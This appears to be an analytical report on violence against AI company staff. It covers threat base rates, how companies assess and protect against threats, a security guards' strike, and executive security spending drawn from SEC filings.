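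Health-insurance executives would be a closer comparison. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Nobody seems to have published a count of threats against health insurers before and after his death, so the nearest evidence is the online reaction. The Soufan Center found that messages supporting the man accused of attacking Altman's home resembled those after Thompson's killing, but were far fewer. This may be because people hate AI companies less than health insurers, or only because a burnt gate attracts less attention than a murder.

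Thompson's death shows that a short list of past attacks is not good evidence of safety. Few people outside his industry had heard of him, and a list of earlier attacks on health insurers would probably have given little hint of the danger.

### Why threats are a poor guide to attacks

Most people who threaten a public figure never attack one. Most attackers also never threatened their targets, and the main evidence for this is the Exceptional Case Study Project, the Secret Service study of 74 attacks and near-attacks by 83 people. Fein and Vossekuil (1999), in *Assassination in the United States*, call it the first "operational" study of such people, meaning that they designed it to help investigators. They collected court, medical and other records on all 83 and interviewed 24 of them.

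Fein and Vossekuil found that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Of all 83, fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency of a threat. But two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

The study looked back at attackers and had no comparison group of people who made threats and then did nothing, so it cannot show how dangerous a person who makes a threat is. The sample may also be missing would-be attackers whom the police stopped because they had made threats. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge these limits and warn against ignoring threats.

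The Secret Service study is also old, and only three of its 74 incidents involved business executives, against 25 involving presidents. Before 1996, people who threatened a stranger usually had to mail a letter or make a telephone call. A threat now takes a few seconds to send, so the share that lead to anything has presumably fallen. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes a later study of 56 attacks, which found that almost none of the attackers wanted fame, whereas many of the people in the Secret Service study did. If motives can change that much, the way attackers communicate may have changed too.

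### Finding one attacker among a thousand

Even a good screening method struggles with events this rare. Suppose that 1,000 people send alarming messages to an AI company and that one of them will attack. The company has a screen that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else, which would be an excellent result for a test of human intentions. On average, it would sort the senders like this:

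| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 | 49.95 | 50.85 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 949.05 | 949.15 |
| Total | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |

The screen flags about 51 people. The chance that any one of them is the attacker is 0.9 divided by 50.85, or just under 2%. The chance is this low because only one of the 1,000 people screened is dangerous, so even a good screen flags mostly harmless people.

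Cutting the false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the chance to about 8%. If false alarms stayed at 5% but only one sender in 10,000 were an attacker, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. The true proportion of attackers is unknown, but one in 1,000 may well be too high. Even if ten of the Capitol Police's cases in 2025 had led to an attack, which would be a very high number, the proportion would be about one in 1,500.

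A flag is still useful. A flagged person is about 18 times more likely to be the attacker than a sender picked at random, which easily justifies a closer look, such as a conversation with someone who knows him. But a flag would be a very poor basis for an arrest, because 98% of the people arrested would be harmless.

Hayes, of the Security Executive Council, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale, with one serious person among hundreds of thousands posting "inappropriate things". A profile of the typical attacker would not solve it. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues point out in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* that when violence is this rare, most people who fit a profile will never commit any. A profile can also miss an actual attacker. The accepted profile in 1975 described a slight, unemployed, foreign-born man between 20 and 40, but Sara Jane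 Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties.

The example also leaves out anyone who never writes to the company. If attackers today behave like those in the Secret Service study, even perfect screening of direct threats would miss at least nine in ten of them. Screening messages to a chatbot may catch more of them, because most attackers in the study left their warnings with friends or in diaries, and some people confide in a chatbot in the same way.

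### Do people support violence against AI leaders?

No 2026 survey seems to have asked Americans whether violence against AI leaders is justified, and the closest questions are about politics. In late April, YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) asked 1,115 US adult citizens, "Is it ever justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies?" Of these, 5% said it sometimes is, 84% said it never is, and 11% were unsure. In May, Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) found that about 7% of 504 adults thought it acceptable to physically assault someone in support of a political cause they agreed with.

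In 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how extreme ideas spread online, asked 1,264 US residents about murdering Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. According to Gript, 31% thought it at least somewhat justified. The Blaze's *Leftists normalizing 'assassination culture'* reports that just over 4% chose "completely justified". The answers probably have very little to do with AI, because Musk was then a prominent and divisive figure in national politics and the same survey asked about killing Donald Trump.

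Small percentages like these may not reflect real support for violence. TribLive cites an estimate that 4% to 7% of respondents in online surveys pick answers arbitrarily, which could account for everyone who chose the most extreme option. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA at Ohio State University, reports that when the university's researchers used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had meant, far fewer endorsed violence than in ordinary polls. Good Authority describes research in which many more people accepted intimidation, such as threatening messages, than accepted violence, which is consistent with there being many threats and few attacks.

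There is no sign of a broad shift in opinion before 2026 either. A survey of more than 8,000 adults found that support for political violence, and willingness to take part in it, stayed largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026). But surveys are a weak guide to attacks, because one per cent of American adults is more than two million people and a single person can carry out an attack.

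### Is the danger rising?

Online threats connected with AI and public hostility to data centres both rose in the spring of 2026. There is much less evidence on physical attacks. The only clear attack on an AI executive's home has been the firebombing of Altman's on 10 April. The gunfire there, which Fortune (2026) dates to two days later, may have been unrelated to him.

The increase from no such attacks in 2025 to one in 2026 could easily be chance. If attacks came at a steady average of one a year, 37% of years would have none. A single attack in a year is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

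A broader count includes more cases, but there is more disagreement about which ones belong. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing it. In June the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior government officials at the White House, and the grievances behind it reportedly included data centres' use of water. Gibson's case clearly belongs in a count of violence over AI, but it is unclear whether the White House plot does.

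The three incidents at two homes within four days are unlikely to have been imitations of one another, because Fein and Vossekuil found that the idea of an attack usually develops over weeks, months or years. No comparable attack on an AI executive's home has come to light since. That is mildly encouraging, but executives have had more reason to take precautions since April, and a person who first became angry that spring might not act until much later.

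As a very rough estimate, if about 30 AI leaders are famous enough to attract a violent stranger, one attack in a year means each faces an annual risk of about 3%. Given the uncertainty about the true average number of attacks per year, that figure could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to almost 20%, and the risk must be far greater for Altman than for the least famous of the 30. The risk to ordinary employees is much lower. If AI company staff have worked 10,000 person-years without anyone being injured in an attack, each employee's annual risk of such an injury is probably below one in 3,000. But this assumes that injuries happen one at a time, and the estimate could be badly wrong because a single gunman in an office could injure many people.

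There is reason to expect the danger to grow, although the counts cannot show that it already has. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that AI is creating social conditions from which violence has emerged before. He also expects that as technology executives become harder to reach, angry people will target unguarded local officials instead. The shooting at Gibson's home is consistent with that, but it happened before the attack on Altman's home, so tighter security for executives probably doesn't explain it.

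The Secret Service study suggests a less ideological route to violence. More than half of the attackers and near-attackers had suffered a major setback, such as a bereavement, a breakup or the loss of a job, in the year before they acted. Many people suffer such setbacks without hurting anyone. But if AI puts a large number of people out of work, more people will be dealing with a major setback at the same time, and they will have an obvious company to blame.

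## How do AI companies protect their people?

An AI company's security team has to determine which of the people who alarm it are dangerous, and put barriers between staff and anyone it misses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its full procedures, since attackers could read them, but job advertisements, interviews and police records give a fair outline.

### One message, from arrival to closure

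A customer might write to an AI company's support address, "You ruined my business. I know where your chief executive lives, and I'm done waiting." This message is fictional, but it resembles the refund demand that Anthropic received in June 2026.

A support agent will probably read the message first, and has to recognise it as a security matter and know to send it to the security operations centre, a team that watches alarms, cameras, news alerts and incoming reports at all hours. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and calls its centre the Global Security Operations Center. The staff would save the exact words, look for earlier contact from the same man and find out where the chief executive is, but if the man is already in the lobby, they would deal with him first.

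Companies also receive threats through social media, telephone calls and their own chatbots, and sometimes learn of a threat from a third party, as when Stop AI warned companies about Sam Kirchner. A tip from someone who knows the person is probably more useful than most direct threats, because attackers confide in friends more often than they warn their targets.

An analyst then has to judge whether the man is moving towards violence, and his behaviour is better evidence than his wording. The analyst checks whether he has bought a weapon or tried to get near the chief executive before, and whether he has just lost his job or his marriage. In this message, the claim to know where the chief executive lives suggests research, and "done waiting" suggests a deadline. But the man also has a complaint that somebody could settle, and a sympathetic call from customer service might protect everyone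 better than an extra guard. The operations centre gives the analyst its records of earlier incidents and passes on anything new, such as a second message.

Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist in August 2026. According to Boguslaw, the specialist would "investigate specific threats, actors, and events" and write finished assessments on subjects including terrorism, crime and activism. Boguslaw objects to the inclusion of activism. He also quotes one of the company's security managers, who said on a podcast in 2025 that the goal was to make the work "proactive and predictive". It is reasonable to try to notice when a known person is becoming more threatening, but attacks are so rare that identifying future attackers among strangers is nearly impossible.

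If the analyst is still worried, the company opens a person-of-interest file. It would normally hold the man's name and photograph, his messages, a timeline, the current assessment and a review date. Staff use the file mainly to connect events that look trivial on their own. A receptionist may remember a strange visitor in March and a support agent may remember an abusive email in May, but without a shared record nobody would know that the visitor sent the email. The operations centre gives his photograph to the guards who might meet him and adds each new incident to the file. Anthropic says its own process allows it to "catch escalation patterns early".

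The company can keep watching someone it considers a threat, warn people, call the police, or do all three. It may warn only the chief executive's family, or it may warn staff more widely, as OpenAI did during its November 2025 lockdown, when it told them to hide their badges. People who receive too many wide warnings stop reading them. The operations centre sends the alert, checks that staff are safe and stays in contact with the police.

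The hardest of these decisions is whether to call the police. In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for reporting a ChatGPT user was a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, but the company's leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold and banned the account without reporting it. Eight months later Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members, five schoolchildren and an educator in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

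None of the victims worked in AI, but a security team faces the same choice when its own colleagues are threatened. Requiring a threat to be "credible" is sensible, but requiring it to be "imminent" is harder to defend, because most attacks develop slowly and a company that waits for imminence will stay silent for most of the build-up. Banning the account also prevented OpenAI from seeing what the user would have typed there next. A call to the police might not have prevented the killings, since local officers already knew about other worrying behaviour.

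A lower threshold for reporting users to the police can also harm people. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the Florida woman who said she used Claude as a diary now faces a second-degree felony charge. The report may have saved lives if she meant what she wrote, but if she didn't, she may go to prison for something she thought was private.

Someone eventually has to close the customer's case, but his silence is a poor reason to do so, because he may have stopped giving warnings without calming down. It is more reassuring if he has received his refund and found other work, or if police have visited him and found nothing to worry about, as they did in South Korea. A careful analyst also writes down what would reopen the case, such as a lawsuit the customer is about to lose. The operations centre removes his photograph from the reception desk but keeps a record,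 so that staff will know his history if he writes again in a year.

### Barriers at the office

All of this depends on a warning, and some attackers give none that reaches the company. Physical barriers work even against attackers the company didn't know about.

Badge readers, turnstiles and a guard at reception protect everyone in a building equally, but they depend on everyone in it not to let strangers follow them inside. The man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April 2026 got in behind an employee with a badge. Most people find it awkward to ask a stranger to use their own badge.

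AI companies divide their offices into zones so that people allowed into one part cannot freely enter the rest. OpenAI keeps its private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors, with different access rules for each area, and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025. Meta has a building for its superintelligence laboratory that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

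Companies build zones mainly to protect secrets, such as the "highly confidential" discussions that prosecutors say took place in the room allegedly bugged at OpenAI (Uren, 2026, *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*). But a locked door between the lobby and the desks also slows down an armed intruder, giving people on the other side time to hide or leave. For an ordinary researcher, this delay may be the most useful effect of zones.

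Vetting guards against people who seek jobs at a company to gain inside access. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. The company has recruited from the US intelligence services for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its employees.

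Counterintelligence hiring at AI companies is growing quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Revelio Labs workforce data, compiled by Reuters, showing that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Counterintelligence means stopping spies, so these figures are little evidence of protection from an angry customer. They are more relevant to a state's attempt to coerce a researcher, which might at first look like ordinary espionage.

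### Protection outside the office

A badge reader is no help on the way home. Outside the office, protection becomes personal, and most of it goes to executives.

Home security usually means alarms, cameras, stronger doors and sometimes guards. A driver with security training takes the executive from one protected building to the next. For trips and public events, the security team studies the destination in advance, plans how the executive will arrive and leave, and watches for trouble nearby. Anthropic has advertised for a *Head of Protective Services* to do this planning, use protective intelligence and manage the outside firms that supply bodyguards.

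Boguslaw describes one such trip, apparently in 2024. An Anthropic executive was visiting a large city where activists had planned a protest, and the organisers moved it to an earlier time. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice of the change, and the security team took the executive to the hotel by a different route. The manager of Anthropic's operations centre said the executive would otherwise have run "right into the heart of the disruption". He told this story on a podcast alongside Samdesk's chief executive, so it was partly an advertisement, and the protest might have been entirely peaceful.

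Removing personal data from the web is a less visible measure. Many companies collect home addresses, telephone numbers and relatives' names and sell them to anyone who pays, and an employer can hire a service to demand their deletion. The service has to keep repeating these requests because the same details reappear from public records and new sales. If Daniel Moreno-Gama did carry a list of AI executives' addresses, as prosecutors allege, this work deserves more attention than it gets. It is also the easiest personal measure to offer everyone, since a deletion request is no harder to write for an engineer than for a chief executive.

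The Information's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* reports that business has boomed for security firms since the attack on Sam Altman's home, and that their rich clients want guards who are "smarter, chummier" than the traditional kind. Getting on with the client matters because clients can ignore advice. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns about a suspicious relationship, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

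Corporate programmes usually divide protection in roughly this way, and the little that AI companies have disclosed is consistent with it:

| Layer | Executives | Ordinary researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and badges at the entrance | Yes | Yes |
| Zones inside the office | Yes | Yes, though mainly to protect secrets |
| Assessment of threats | Yes, often with active searching | Yes, once somebody reports a threat |
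| Removal of personal data | Usually | Depends on the employer |
| Travel planning | Yes | Mainly for risky destinations |
| Home security | For the most exposed, and often their families | Rarely, and usually after a specific threat |
| Driver or bodyguard | For the most exposed | Rarely |

Anthropic's advertisement describes the programme as covering "company executives and other key personnel". It does not define "other key personnel", which could include a researcher who has become well known or whose knowledge is unusually valuable. Everyone else relies on the police once they leave the building, as people in most jobs do.

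### The guards' strike

Office security, which covers all staff, depends on guards whom the AI companies do not employ. On 2 September 2026 a union of California security guards, SEIU-United Service Workers West, authorised a strike that covered guards at OpenAI and Anthropic. These guards work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The headline is misleading because the union represents about 14,000 guards in total, many of whom work at hospitals, film studios, transport hubs and other companies' offices. It is unclear how many guard AI companies.

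The main dispute was over pay. The contractors first offered a rise of 25 cents an hour over four years, according to Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026), the union's own account. 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies* (2026) puts the median pay of security officers at $20.09 an hour, against $28.16 for all workers in California, so the offer would have raised a typical guard's pay by about 1.2% in total. The contractors later offered more, but still not enough for the union, which wanted $30 an hour, family health cover and better training. Jerry Longoria, who has guarded buildings in San Francisco for Allied Universal for more than 20 years, said he lived in a single room with a shared bathroom and kitchen.

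Anthropic reacted before the guards had even voted. Allied Universal, its contractor, warned that guards might walk out, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home on Monday 24 and Tuesday 25 August. The union said it had neither authorised a strike nor threatened one that week, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*. (Boguslaw presents the advice as a response to the vote, but Maxwell's article appeared eight days before it.)

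TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* calls the instruction a smart precaution. It caused little disruption, since Anthropic requires most staff to be in the office only a quarter of the time, but it moved people from the place where they had the most protection to homes where nearly all of them had none. Ordinary employees were probably still safer at home, because an angry stranger can find an office far more easily than the homes of people whose names he doesn't know. The same reasoning does not apply to a famous executive, whose home may be as easy to find as the office.

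On Tuesday 15 September the guards gave 72 hours' notice of a strike, and the union said the guards who might walk out protected Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头“看门人”要罢工，办公室可能被迫关闭* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. Thousands of guards across California stopped work that Friday after months of talks with 15 contractors and other employers, KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports. No news outlet appears to have reported a settlement by early December, and there is no sign of an attack on an AI company's office during the walkout.

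Anthropic could not have ended the dispute by itself because it was not a party to the talks, but it could presumably have told its contractor that it was willing to pay more. A company that spends heavily on protecting its executives has an interest in the pay of the person at the front desk, who dealt with the intruder in April.

Guards' training and experience also matter. California requires licensed guards to complete 32 hours of training within six months of registering and eight more hours each year, according to KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026). A University of California, Berkeley study cited by Local News Matters found that turnover among Bay Area security staff was almost twice that of other private-sector workers. A person-of-interest file is much less useful if the guards who studied it leave before the person shows up.

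Guards' duties are also unclear in an emergency. Contractors commonly expect guards to "observe and report", but Stephen Boardman, a union representative, said that officers often have no choice but to do more. In his example, a customer stabbed a guard at a San Francisco pharmacy in 2024, and Allied Universal then fired the guard for allegedly going beyond his job by confronting the man. The union has an interest in telling such stories, and an AI company may ask more of its guards than a pharmacy does. But the guard who rushed to stop the intruder at Anthropic did more than observe, and it would make no sense for a contractor to discourage that.

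### Do these measures work?

Guards have stopped intruders at AI companies, but clear examples of attacks they prevented are hard to find. In Anthropic's lobby, a guard stopped a man after the badge reader had failed, which is a good reason to have more than one layer of security. But police made no arrest, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the man may only have wanted to deliver a warning.

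The incident at OpenAI's headquarters on 10 April is a better candidate for a case where protection worked. If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, the guards and the police who arrested him there probably prevented serious violence. It remains uncertain how much the guards contributed and what he would have done without them.

Chance seems to have played a larger part at Altman's home earlier that morning. The guard there did not prevent the attack, but the firebomb struck only the gate. The gate helped by keeping strangers away from the house, but another attack might not end as harmlessly.

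The other measures have had no public test, and their successes would be very hard to detect because the only sign would be that no attack happened. There is no known case of an attacker failing to find an AI executive because a company had deleted an address, or of a driver escaping an ambush. Anthropic's person-of-interest files did contain some of the people it later reported to police, but nobody knows whether any of them would have attacked.

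The absence of attacks during the guards' strike is also weak evidence. If attacks on AI companies averaged one a year, about 98% of weeks would pass without one, with or without guards. Such a low rate also makes any protection programme hard to evaluate. The industry would need about three years without an attack before chance became an unlikely explanation (the probability of a three-year gap would be about 5%). Even then, nobody could tell whether guards, deleted addresses or a calmer public was the reason.

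Companies could learn more from frequent events. They can send someone to try to tailgate into the building and count how many employees object, or measure how long a threatening message takes to reach an analyst. Anthropic took nearly four days to report the man with the rifle, which looks poor by that measure. Anthropic has advertised for a head of protective services who would report regularly on "program effectiveness and incident metrics", so it presumably has some figures of this kind. It could publish a few of them, such as its usual delay in reporting a serious threat, without helping an attacker.

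## What does protection cost, and who receives it?

Large technology companies typically spend between $1 million and $7 million a year protecting a chief executive, though Meta spends about $25 million on Mark Zuckerberg. These figures are public because US securities law requires listed companies, and companies about to list, to report what they give their most senior executives. No company appears to have published what it spends on protecting researchers.

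### What companies have reported

Anthropic's exact figures come from its stock-market filing, which Dina (2026) checked directly for *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. Most of the other figures come from proxy statements, which listed companies send shareholders before an annual meeting. These include Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Nvidia's, published in May 2026. *Meta spends more guarding Mark Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon* (Smith, 2025) provides the figures for Alphabet and Amazon, which are for 2024 and so a year older.

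| Company | Period | Person | Security | Personal flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Calendar 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | $2,745,874 | $97,055 |
| Anthropic | Calendar 2025 | Daniela Amodei, president | $1,293,629 | No figure |
| Meta | Calendar 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | $8,498,301, plus a $14,000,000 allowance | $2,467,562 |
| Nvidia | Fiscal 2026, ended 25 January 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive | $3,975,533 | None; he repays the company |
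| Alphabet | 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | $6.8 million | No figure |
| Amazon | 2024 | Andy Jassy, chief executive | $1.1 million | No figure |
| Amazon | 2024 | Jeff Bezos, former chief executive | $1.6 million | No figure |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Satya Nadella, chief executive | No separate figure | No figure |
| OpenAI | None | Sam Altman, chief executive | Nothing public | Nothing public |

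Despite its name, Nvidia's fiscal 2026 covers almost the same months as calendar 2025.

Smith does not give Microsoft's spending separately, but reports that six companies together spent about $7 million less than Meta in 2024. Subtracting the four known amounts from the six-company total leaves roughly $7 million for Microsoft and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks combined.

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what it spends on protecting Altman. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft stock-market filing and said it had not decided when to list its shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). There is no sign of a public version yet. OpenAI would have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it started marketing the shares to investors, and the filing would probably include the first public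 figure for the cost of Altman's protection.

Nvidia's spending on security and minor benefits for Huang rose from $2.5 million in fiscal 2024 to $4.0 million in fiscal 2026, but Meta's direct security costs for Zuckerberg fell from $10.4 million in 2024 to $8.5 million in 2025. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's costs rose, because it gave no figure for 2024. All these periods ended before the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, so any effect of the attack on spending will first appear in documents published in 2027.

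### Who is covered

Companies spend far less on security for executives below the chief executive. In 2025 Meta spent $1,027,700 on personal security for its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, $124,527 for its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and $35,261 for its chief financial officer, Susan Li. It reported no security costs for its chief product officer. Meta says it provides these measures in response to specific threats, and Bosworth had no such costs in the two previous years. Nvidia reported no personal security for its four other named executives.

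Anthropic started protecting its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in 2026, but has not said what this costs. Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia also protect relatives of their top executives.

No researcher appears in these disclosures, but companies have to report individual benefits only for directors and a few senior executives, so researchers could receive protection without being listed. Anthropic protects "other key personnel," who may include researchers.

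### Why the figures are hard to compare

Lin calculates that Meta spent more than eight times as much on security for Zuckerberg as Anthropic spent on security for Dario Amodei. The arithmetic is right, but the difference in protection is probably smaller because Zuckerberg's $14 million allowance is taxable. Meta withholds the tax, and he must spend the rest on security for himself and his family.

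Meta pays the tax on other executives' security, a benefit known as a gross-up, and the amounts for Li and Bosworth imply a tax rate of about 53%. At that rate, Zuckerberg's allowance would leave about $6.6 million for protection after tax. Adding the direct costs gives about $15 million, or between five and six times Amodei's figure.

Aircraft costs can distort the comparison even more. Huang repays Nvidia for personal flights, so they add nothing to his total, whereas Zuckerberg's added almost $2.5 million to his. Palantir, a data-analysis company, spent about $17.2 million in 2025 to use an aircraft owned by its chief executive, Alex Karp, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research company. That sum included personal travel under his security programme, but it should not all be counted as security spending.

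None of the companies reports the cost of protecting relatives separately from that of protecting the executive. One-off work can also inflate the cost reported for a single year. ServiceNow, a software company, spent $1.89 million on its chief executive's home security in 2024, including new systems and upgrades that it presumably will not buy every year.

The largest gap in reported spending may be what companies treat as ordinary corporate security. Office guards, the security operations centre and protection on business trips help keep an executive safe, but do not normally count as pay. A company whose existing staff watch the chief executive's house may report less than one that hires an outside firm to do the same work. An executive may also have security that the company doesn't pay for. Tesla reported only $500,000 for Elon Musk in 2024, but Smith notes that Musk has his own security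 company.

### Why companies report security as pay

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies to report the pay of their "named executive officers". At most large companies, these are the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executives, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

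Executive pay includes perquisites, or perks. Under 2006 SEC guidance, a benefit that is partly personal is a perk even if the company has a good business reason for it, unless it is directly and integrally related to the executive's job. A guard at home or on a family holiday is therefore a perk, but a guard at the office is not. Meta and Nvidia both report the cost of their chief executives' security, though they say they do not regard it as a personal benefit.

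Panellists at an SEC roundtable discussed how difficult it is for companies to have to disclose personal security as a perk, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). An SEC proposal earlier in 2026 left pay disclosure rules for the largest companies unchanged, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026) noted that revised rules on executive security might follow.

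They came on 13 November, when the SEC (2026) proposed three changes that matter here:

- Most companies would report on only two named executives, the chief executive and the chief financial officer.
- They would have to report perks only if an executive's total reached $150,000, up from $10,000.
- They would have more freedom to decide whether a benefit is a perk at all, provided that their decision was reasonable and made in good faith.

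The SEC has only proposed these changes, and companies must still use the current rules for their 2027 proxy statements. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies would have to comply starting in 2029 but could choose to do so a year earlier.

The public could then lose much of the information in the table above. Anthropic would no longer have to report what it spends on Daniela Amodei, and Meta could leave out Olivan and Bosworth. The freedom to define perks might matter more, because Meta and Nvidia already argue that their chief executives' security is not a perk and might stop reporting it. Morrison Foerster reports that investors were more supportive of the current rules than companies were.

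#### How a security study affects tax

An executive may also owe income tax on the protection. Treasury Regulation 1.132-5(m) covers secure transport, such as an armoured car or a driver with security training. The extra cost is excluded from the executive's taxable income only if the employer has a specific reason to fear for that person's safety, such as a death threat. The employer must normally also provide security around the clock.

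The tax exemption for safer transport can apply without round-the-clock protection if an independent consultant reasonably concludes in a security study that the executive doesn't need such protection, and the employer consistently follows the consultant's narrower recommendations. The executive still owes tax on the ordinary value of a personal journey. The study doesn't directly affect SEC disclosure, so a company may have to report a benefit on which the executive owes no tax.

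Tax rules may partly explain the wording in company documents. Nvidia cites a "bona fide business-oriented security concern", the phrase used in the tax regulation, and Anthropic's board made a very similar finding after a security firm studied the risks to the Amodeis. Because companies have a tax reason to use this wording, it is weak evidence of how serious the danger is, though the danger may well be real.

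### Is it a good use of shareholders' money?

The main argument for the spending is that losing a chief executive could cost shareholders far more than guarding one. Hudson Labs lists Nvidia's market value as $5.11 trillion. If Huang's death would reduce that by only 1%, shareholders would lose about $51 billion, so spending $4 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered his annual risk of violent death by one in 13,000. For Zuckerberg, with Meta worth $1.61 trillion and protection costing $25.1 million, the risk would have to fall by about one in 640.

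The 1% figure is invented, and nobody knows how much guards reduce the risk. But Nvidia's threshold is so low that the case for protecting Huang holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions. The case for protecting Zuckerberg is less clear, particularly for the last few million dollars, which probably buy much less safety than the first few.

A second argument is that the employer should pay because the job causes the danger. Meta says its security assessments have identified specific threats to Zuckerberg that arise from his position. Even an executive rich enough to hire his own guards might choose less protection than shareholders would want, because guards are intrusive. A board that pays for protection can insist on it, and Meta says it requires Zuckerberg's security measures for the company's benefit.

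However, some of this money looks like ordinary pay. Meta gave Zuckerberg the same $14 million allowance in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although threats presumably changed, and he can carry any unused part into another year. Meta also pays for his personal use of aircraft he owns, and its security costs include the use of accommodation he owns.

Meta replies that Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or new shares. His total reported pay of $25.1 million was close to Olivan's $24.5 million, so he was not unusually well paid even if all of it was a reward. That is a reasonable defence of the total, but it does little to show that he needs $14 million of extra security. The direct costs are easier to defend because they are payments for particular services.

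About 89% of the votes at Meta's 2025 annual meeting supported its executive pay in a non-binding ballot. Meta's figures imply that Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes, so if he voted in favour, more than a quarter of the other votes were against. The ballot covered the whole pay programme, and those objections may have had nothing to do with security. Meta does not have to hold another such vote until 2028.

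### What would it cost to protect 200 researchers?

Suppose an AI company decided to protect 200 of its researchers. The annual cost would depend almost entirely on which existing programme it copied:

| Basis | Cost per person | Cost for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's security in 2025 | $2.75 million | $550 million |
| Daniela Amodei's security in 2025 | $1.29 million | $259 million |
| A figure sometimes quoted for witness protection | $80,000 | $16 million |
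| Susan Li's security in 2025, including the tax Meta paid | $74,468 | $15 million |

These totals are not forecasts. The $550 million figure assumes that every researcher is as exposed as one of the most famous people in the industry, though most would not be recognised in public. It also leaves out savings from sharing drivers, analysts and alarm monitoring. But a company that tried to hire bodyguards for 200 people at once might have to pay more per bodyguard.

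The $80,000 figure is hard to trace to a firm source. Witness protection is a poor model because it moves people and gives them new identities, which a researcher who publishes papers and goes to the office every day could not accept. At the median California guard's wage of $20.09 an hour, $80,000 a year would pay for one guard for about 11 hours a day, before the contractor's other costs and profit. The same amount could pay for alarms, the removal of personal data and occasional help after a threat. Meta's spending on Li suggests that a large company sometimes provides protection at about this price.

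A realistic programme would probably mix the two levels of protection. If protecting ten well-known researchers cost as much per person as protecting Daniela Amodei, and protecting the other 190 cost $80,000 each, the total would be about $28 million a year.

Even the cheapest option is expensive for the risk of violence it removes. If each researcher's annual chance of injury in an attack is one in 3,000, roughly the upper limit estimated earlier for ordinary employees, 200 researchers would suffer an average of one injury every 15 years. A programme that cost $16 million a year and prevented every attack would therefore cost $240 million per injury prevented, and the $550 million version would cost more than $8 billion. It would make more sense to concentrate protection on researchers who have received threats or become famous, unless what the others know gives someone a reason to kidnap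 them.

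## Could a researcher be kidnapped or coerced for what they know?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone abducting an AI researcher for technical knowledge. A long abduction would be hard to hide because the researcher's family and colleagues would ask questions. A successful threat would be much easier to hide, since the victim might be back at work the next morning and have strong reasons to stay silent. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers haven't been kidnapped for what they know, but much weaker evidence that they haven't been coerced in other ways.

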